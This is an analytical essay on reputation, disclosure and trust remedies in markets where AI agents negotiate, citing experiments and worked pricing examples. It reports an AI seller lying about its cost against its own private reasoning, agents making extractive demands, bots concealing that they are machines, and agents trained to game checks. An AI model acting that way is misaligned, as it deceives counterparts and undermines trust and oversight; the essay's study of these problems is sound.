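Much of what a seller might prove concerns its past conduct, so the value of the proof depends on how somebody recorded that conduct. In an earlier example, a guarded buyer who counted every stall as bad faith put the share of good-faith sellers at 35% instead of 70%, because half of the good-faith sellers stalled after a hard offer. A platform that kept the opening offers could correct the mistake:

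share in good faith = share that did not stall ÷ chance that a good-faith seller does not stall

After hard offers, this gives 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 70%. The correction is only as accurate as the second figure, though. If the platform thought only 40% of good-faith sellers put up with a hard offer, it would estimate the share at 88%.

The same reasoning applies to one seller's rating. In this example, a stall after an open offer proves bad faith, while a stall after a hard offer lowers the chance of good faith only from 70% to 54%. A rating should therefore give less weight to replies to hard offers, but not ignore them. If it ignored them, a bad-faith seller could stall after any hard offer without hurting its rating, and might even try to provoke hard offers.

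Letting old results expire could free an agent from the learning trap described earlier, in which two bad encounters lowered its estimate of the share of family X in good faith from 67% to 55% and it stopped testing. Once those results expire, the estimate returns to 67% and the agent tries openness again. If the true share is 70%, each open encounter is worth about £15 more to the agent than a guarded one. If it is 20%, the agent loses an average of £60 each time and typically gives up again after two or three encounters, having lost about £160 in total. An agent with hundreds of deals ahead of it has good reason to take that risk, but an agent with only five does not.

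Recording successes as carefully as failures may help buyers too. Onuchic notes that the employer in Bardhi and colleagues' model would choose to learn from successes if it could.

Buyers can read the same rating differently for different groups, so Che and colleagues suggest designing ratings to counteract this. In the earlier example based on their model, well-rated sellers from family X traded so rarely that buyers corrected a wrong rating at a rate of only 0.1 per month, compared with 1 per month in family Y. If the platform also tested family X's well-rated sellers 0.9 times a month, with tests that never missed a wrong rating, a good rating would be equally reliable in both families.

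### Paying for trial encounters

A guarded buyer produces little evidence for any rating, so somebody may have to pay it to be open. The payment can be small if the family's reputation is worse than it deserves. The agent in the learning trap, with its estimate at 55%, expects to lose about £8 by being open with the next seller. A subsidy slightly above that would persuade it, and if the true share is 70%, it gains £15 on average, excluding the subsidy. After one good result it expects to lose only £2.50, and after two in a row it no longer needs a subsidy.

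A deserved but self-fulfilling reputation costs more to change. In family X's bad equilibrium, a buyer who is open after a clean check loses an average of £40, because two-thirds of those sellers are in bad faith. A platform could offer buyers a guarantee that refunds £60 of the £90 they lose by being open with a bad-faith seller. The buyer's expected gain is then

(1/3 × £60) − (2/3 × £30) = 0

The buyer just breaks even, and the guarantee costs the platform £40 per open negotiation. If 70% of sellers respond by preparing, only 18% of those with a clean check are in bad faith. The cost falls to about £11, and buyers would stay open without the guarantee, so the platform can withdraw it. This works only if sellers hear about the guarantee, have time to prepare and expect buyers to remain open afterwards. In the experiment by Dianat and colleagues, most of the hiring gap returned when the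 subsidy ended.

Craig and Fryer favour two-sided insurance, under which the government would offer a job to any worker who appears qualified but gets no offer from an employer. They prove that no other policy does better in their model and that the insurance can't harm the disadvantaged group. For the espresso sellers, a platform might promise to buy machines from any seller with clean checks whom buyers turn away.

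A promise of payment may cost very little if everyone believes it. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) gives an example in which two firms choose a message format for their negotiating agents. Each firm prefers a different format, but both lose if the formats don't match. A mediator promises a bonus to any firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. The espresso guarantee would still cost something, because even a good check lets some bad-faith sellers through.

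### Who chooses the rule

Someone has to run these remedies, and that party may have interests of its own. Suppose the marketplace in the pricing example takes 10% of each sale. In the group with a high-value share of 0.4, it earns 4 per buyer if the seller knows only the average, and 6.4 under the partial disclosure that gives buyers a gain of 12. It earns the most, 7.6, if it reveals every buyer's value to the seller, which leaves buyers with no gain. The marketplace would help the buyers only if it worried about losing them to another marketplace, or if a regulator required it.

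The designer must also keep to its rule after traders have responded to it. Suppose a platform knows which sellers are in good faith and wants buyers to be open as often as possible. When only 20% of family X prepares, the platform can recommend all of the good-faith sellers and one in six of the others. Then 60% of the recommended sellers are in good faith, which is just enough for buyers to be open with them. Like the judge, the buyers gain nothing on average from this advice. But it gives sellers a strong reason to prepare, since preparing raises their chance of a recommendation from 17% to 100%, and at least 85% of them would do so. Once 85% are in good faith, however, the platform could recommend everyone and buyers would still be open. Sellers who foresaw this would have less reason to prepare.

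Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings in which commitment is realistic. US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Schools fix their grading policies in advance, and medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. A negotiation platform could similarly publish its rating formula and let auditors check the ratings against it.

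Some markets have no obvious designer. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that platforms often know more about users and the market than any one participant does, which would let them fill the role. But they note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority that could impose payments. Bergemann and Morris distinguish a literal reading of information design from a metaphorical one, in which the models describe the outcomes that different information could produce, even if nobody can choose among them.

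### Privacy and gaming

Most of the remedies require data that traders might prefer to keep private. Even a platform that only hides labels must keep collecting them, or it can't tell whether the pooled share is still below one-third. Giving traders control over their own data may not protect them, because the other side can draw conclusions from a refusal to share. In 2008, the US Congress banned health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, and *From Design to Disclosure* connects the ban to the worry that people would feel compelled to reveal their results. Its model of insurance has some equilibria in which voluntary disclosure helps customers and others in which it hurts them, so neither a ban nor free choice is always better.

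Narrow proofs would reduce the conflict. A seller's agent could present a signed statement that it has closed fifty deals without a complaint, while keeping the messages and prices from those deals private. The statement would have to cover every deal under the seller's name, because a seller that chose which fifty to count could leave out the bad ones.

Traders will also adapt to any rule they can learn. If records expire, a bad-faith seller has a reason to wait until its worst results drop out, and if newcomers get special treatment, it has a reason to return under a new name. If there are guarantees, a buyer and a seller have a reason to stage a dispute and share the refund. If developers trained their agents to pass the better check and the share of bad-faith sellers who pass rose from 10% to 15%, family X's bad equilibrium would become possible again.

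## Remedies tested: hiding, coarsening and revealing information

The closest test of information design with AI agents on both sides is *Who Should Know What?* (2026). Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues ran ten models in three kinds of market, with three levels of disclosure about the agents' private values. In the main tests, every agent in a market ran on the same model and was instructed to maximise its own gain.

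| Market | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure adds | Full disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap resources | Own values | The other side's ranking of the resources | The other side's exact values |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | Own value or cost | Whether any price would benefit both | The other side's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers submit prices in an auction | Own value or cost | The order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Everyone's exact value or cost |

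### Exact values and harder demands

In the trading game, each agent holds several units of one resource and a single unit of another, and prefers the resource the other agent has more of. In one of the study's preference profiles, agent A has three units of X, worth 10 each to A, and one of Y, worth 90. Agent B has three units of Y, worth 40 each to B, and one of X, worth 60.

| Swap | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
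|---|---|---|---|
| A gives three X for three Y | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| A gives three X for one Y | 60 | 140 | 200 |

If A offers the first swap and B answers with the second, B raises its own gain but lowers A's gain and the total. Erdogan and colleagues call this an extractive counteroffer. B can't tell whether A would give up three X for one Y if it knows only that A prefers Y. With A's exact values, B can see that A would still gain 60 and might accept.

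In markets where B had more room to extract, full disclosure raised the average number of extractive counteroffers between GPT-6 Sol agents from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. As a share of the largest possible total gain, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5. But exact values helped some models that had been missing good trades when they knew only the rankings. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers under full disclosure, yet its total gains rose.

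| Market | Model | Share of possible gains, coarse | Share of possible gains, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

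In the auction, each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time and with no second try. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values the item at 100 and the seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids 75 and the seller asks 60, they trade at 67.50. If they know each other's limits, the buyer may bid 55 and the seller may ask 85, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 60.

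Under full disclosure, sellers on all ten models asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine offered prices further below their values. The submitted prices still paired buyers and sellers who could have captured more than 99% of the possible gains, but in many of those pairs the buyer offered less than the seller asked. Overall gains fell for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

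In the bargaining game, the surplus was fixed, so the researchers scored how evenly each deal divided it:

score = 4 × (value − price) × (price − cost) ÷ (value − cost)²

An even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. In the espresso example, a price of £800 would score 1 and £650 would score 0.44. With a limit of four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would score. With six messages, seven of the ten models did better overall under full disclosure. Grok 4.7, one of the exceptions, reached a deal in every negotiation, but its sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second.

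Exact values were more useful when trades were harder to find. With ten resources to swap instead of two, full disclosure improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. Withholding values also lets negotiators lie about them. In one negotiation under least disclosure, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it had just calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and stopped at 26, just below its own value of 26.6. The seller refused, and both got nothing.

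Another option is to give the exact values to a mediator. In a test with four models, a third agent, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one swap, which both sides could accept or reject. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain. When it had only rankings or less, direct negotiation did better, because the traders could learn about each other by talking. The two setups differed in their instructions and the form of the talks as well as in who had the information, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

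Some tests also paired different models. In the auctions, all six pairings of four models did worse under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In trade, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 did better together with exact values, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse in most markets. One level of disclosure may therefore not suit every model on a platform.

Erdogan and colleagues varied what agents knew about values but never added or removed a group label, so the results can't show whether hiding a seller's model family would make a buyer less suspicious. The results do suggest a risk in replacing labels with facts about the individual. A buyer that knows a seller's exact cost doesn't need to guess it from a label, but it may then demand so much that the deal fails.

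### When employers lose a fact about the individual

Hiding facts about individuals can make a group label matter more. "Ban the box" laws in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction.

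Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call applicants without one. At employers that later had to remove the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers guessed at criminal records from race and overestimated racial differences in conviction rates. This fits Phelps's model, combined with a false belief about the group.

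Later studies reached different conclusions about whether these laws affected employment. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, compared places that adopted the laws at different times. Doleac reports that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were significantly less likely to have a job afterwards. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in that study's coding of the laws. After these corrections, the effect remains in the Current Population Survey, which Doleac and Hansen used for their main estimate, but not in the much larger American Community Survey.

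Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019 and found no systematic effect on men without degrees in any racial group. Where the laws applied, employment among young Black men fell by three to four percentage points between 2004 and 2014 and rose by two points between 2014 and 2019. Kaestner and Wang suspect that the earlier fall is spurious. They also point to weak enforcement, citing a study that found 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still asked about criminal records in 2016.

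These findings are compatible with the callback experiment. Agan and Starr measured responses from employers that had actually removed the question, while the surveys count all jobs, including those at employers that ignored the law or weren't covered by it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a decision maker reacts to a missing fact, and the surveys of how much that reaction matters across a whole labour market.

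A negotiation platform could make a similar mistake by deleting sellers' old complaints while still showing their model families. A buyer's agent could then no longer tell which sellers had drawn complaints, and might treat every seller from family X as if it had.

### Hiding that the counterpart is an AI

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when people do not know that they are dealing with a machine. 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot that ran a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

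People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, regardless of what the researchers had told them about their partner. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less with a bot they knew was a bot than with one they thought was human, which cancelled the bots' advantage. The label had no clear effect in the first round. In the second and third, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. The gap lasted all 50 rounds, so even a long record of a partner's behaviour did not remove the label's effect.

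The bot's side of the game gives some evidence for the third link of the loop, in which a counterpart responds to how it is treated. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. The estimate dropped further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more often. Cooperation with openly identified bots stayed low but did not keep falling, so the result was not a spiral.

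Telling people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human did not help. Another 190 participants received this advice, and they behaved much like those who had not.

Later experiments confirm the effect of the label but suggest ways to avoid it. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play ten rounds with a partner they believed was a bot or a human. All the partners were simple programs, so only the label differed. In the first of the two studies, the main estimate implies that someone with a 50% chance of cooperating with a supposed human would have about a 26% chance of cooperating with a supposed bot.

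Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was a real person. Those who had faced a supposed bot were less cooperative with this person too, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier play. On the same scale, a 50% chance of cooperating fell to about 32%. An unfavourable label on one partner may therefore also harm later partners who were not given that label.

LLM agents can sometimes avoid the machine penalty without hiding anything. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people exchanged messages with a new partner before each round of a prisoner's dilemma. Some agents were told to be selfish, some to help the human, and some to be fair, which meant balancing their own interest against the common one with slightly more weight on their own. People who knew they were facing a fair agent cooperated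 about as often as people facing other people. People cooperated less with the selfish agents and with the helpful ones, which always cooperated and were easy to exploit.

The main results were the same when the researchers did not tell people what kind of partner they had. Hiding this information would therefore have helped these agents little. People still broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to other people, so some difference in treatment remained.

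Another honest remedy is to tell people when a human will receive the machine's earnings. In an experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that people who knew this were considerably more generous and readier to return a favour. Similar information made little difference in the bargaining experiments by Godazgar and by Fu and their colleagues, so the remedy may be weaker when people compete over a fixed sum.

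The wider evidence is mixed. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, but that rewards and punishments can reduce this bias. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people got only anonymous feedback about their group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the partners' labels did not.

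Concealment also raises a problem of consent. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of being deceived in some situations. They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but consider bots that conceal what they are more ethically difficult.

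### Individual records

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* used invented histories to show that a counterpart's past conduct can outweigh its label for the stronger language models. This does not establish whether agents use such records well enough to support cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of encouraging six models to cooperate in four games where each agent could gain at the others' expense. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

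| What the agents had | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the basic game | 7% |
| New partners, with each partner's record and the records of its past partners | 23% |
| New partners, with each partner's own record | 32% |
| The same partner in every round | 59% |
| A mediator that could act for them | 70% |
| Contracts with binding payments | 80% |

Records helped, but less than the other remedies. Adding the history of a partner's past partners did not help further and may have done harm. However, results varied so much between games that the gap between 23% and 32% could be due to chance.

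The agents used the records mostly to punish. They defected at least 80% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. If AI negotiators behaved this way, a seller with a bad record would be worse off and even a good record wouldn't help, so sellers might prefer to stay unknown.

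These games are harder than the problem of mutual suspicion, because an agent did better by defecting whether or not it could trust the other side. In a stag hunt, where each agent does best by matching the other, records solved the cooperation problem for two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use records better. Tewolde and colleagues did not show agents any group labels, so they tested whether records help but not whether records can displace a label.

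Records may also fail to keep sellers honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for services such as repairs, where a customer may never find out whether the work was necessary. Over 16 rounds, reputation had ambiguous effects on the sellers' honesty. Most buyers began entering the market when prices were low, without considering whether the sellers had a reason to cheat them.

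### Identities that agents can't easily discard

A bad record has no force if its owner can start again under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can work honestly or cheat once and return with a new or damaged identity. In simplified form, it stays honest if

gain from cheating ≤ value of the old reputation − value of a fresh start + cost of the new identity + deposit lost

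Suppose an established seller can expect £2,000 in future profits and a newcomer £1,700, a new identity costs £50, and the seller could make £500 by cheating. Without a deposit, the seller would lose only £350 by cheating and starting again under a new identity, so it cheats. Forfeiting a £150 deposit would raise that loss to £500, which is just enough to keep it honest. A good reputation doesn't always prevent cheating, because it also attracts larger orders and so increases what the seller could take. Deposits make honest business more expensive, which may reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its work.

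Developers have built some of the necessary infrastructure. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients and one for validation by third parties. Validation could include attestation, in which an outside party vouches for a fact about an agent, such as which model it runs on. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, adds escrow. A client deposits the payment, and an evaluator decides whether the agent has earned it. Escrow would limit what a trusting buyer could lose, making openness less risky.

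*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concluded that the reputation registry provides none of the guarantees a trust signal needs. The registry publishes feedback, but others must calculate scores and filter out reviews from fake identities. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers only identity and feedback because hardly anyone had used the validation registry.

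None of this work tests whether a verified identity makes a negotiator rely less on a label. Verification might increase that reliance, because an attestation that a seller runs on family X would make the label more trustworthy without adding anything about the seller's conduct. For the identity to replace the label, it would have to be linked to a record of past conduct that buyers could check.

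### Comparing the remedies

The table sets out the main options, the link of the loop that each could weaken, and the evidence so far.

| What the designer hides or shows | Link it could weaken | Evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the model family from agents | Label to expectation | Del Giudice and colleagues found no factions in voting games without labels; no test in price bargaining | Agents can't allow for real differences between families; lost accountability if nobody keeps the label |
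| Hides that a counterpart is an AI | Label to expectation | Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found about ten points more cooperation; Wang and colleagues found that fair LLM agents did not need it | Deception, with no way to ask for consent each time |
| Says that a human receives the AI's earnings | Label to posture | von Schenk and colleagues found better treatment; two bargaining experiments found little change | Reveals something about the principal |
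| Hides an individual's past record | Record to next encounter, but may strengthen the label's effect | Agan and Starr found a much wider racial gap in callbacks; evidence on employment is mixed | Decision makers may guess from the group |
| Shows rankings instead of exact values | Expectation to posture | Erdogan and colleagues found higher auction gains for nine of ten models, but mixed results in trade and bargaining | Agents miss good trades when there are many options |
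| Gives exact values only to a mediator | Expectation to posture | Near-maximum gains in trade for the four models tested | Traders must trust the mediator with their limits |
| Shows individual records | Record to next encounter | Tewolde and colleagues found modest gains in cooperation | Less privacy, fake reviews and little reward for good conduct |
| Verifies identities and requires deposits | Record to next encounter | Theory from Gatta and colleagues; early registries lack basic safeguards | Less anonymity and higher costs for honest agents |

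A platform can hide a label from negotiators and still keep it on record. Del Giudice and colleagues propose that agents see only the capabilities relevant to their task, while the software coordinating them records each agent's provider for debugging and accountability. In an open marketplace, the platform could record every agent's verified model family and principal, and release them to an auditor or after a dispute. Without those records, a café owner whose machine never arrived might not know whom to pursue, and an auditor could not check whether buyers were still treating family X's sellers worse.
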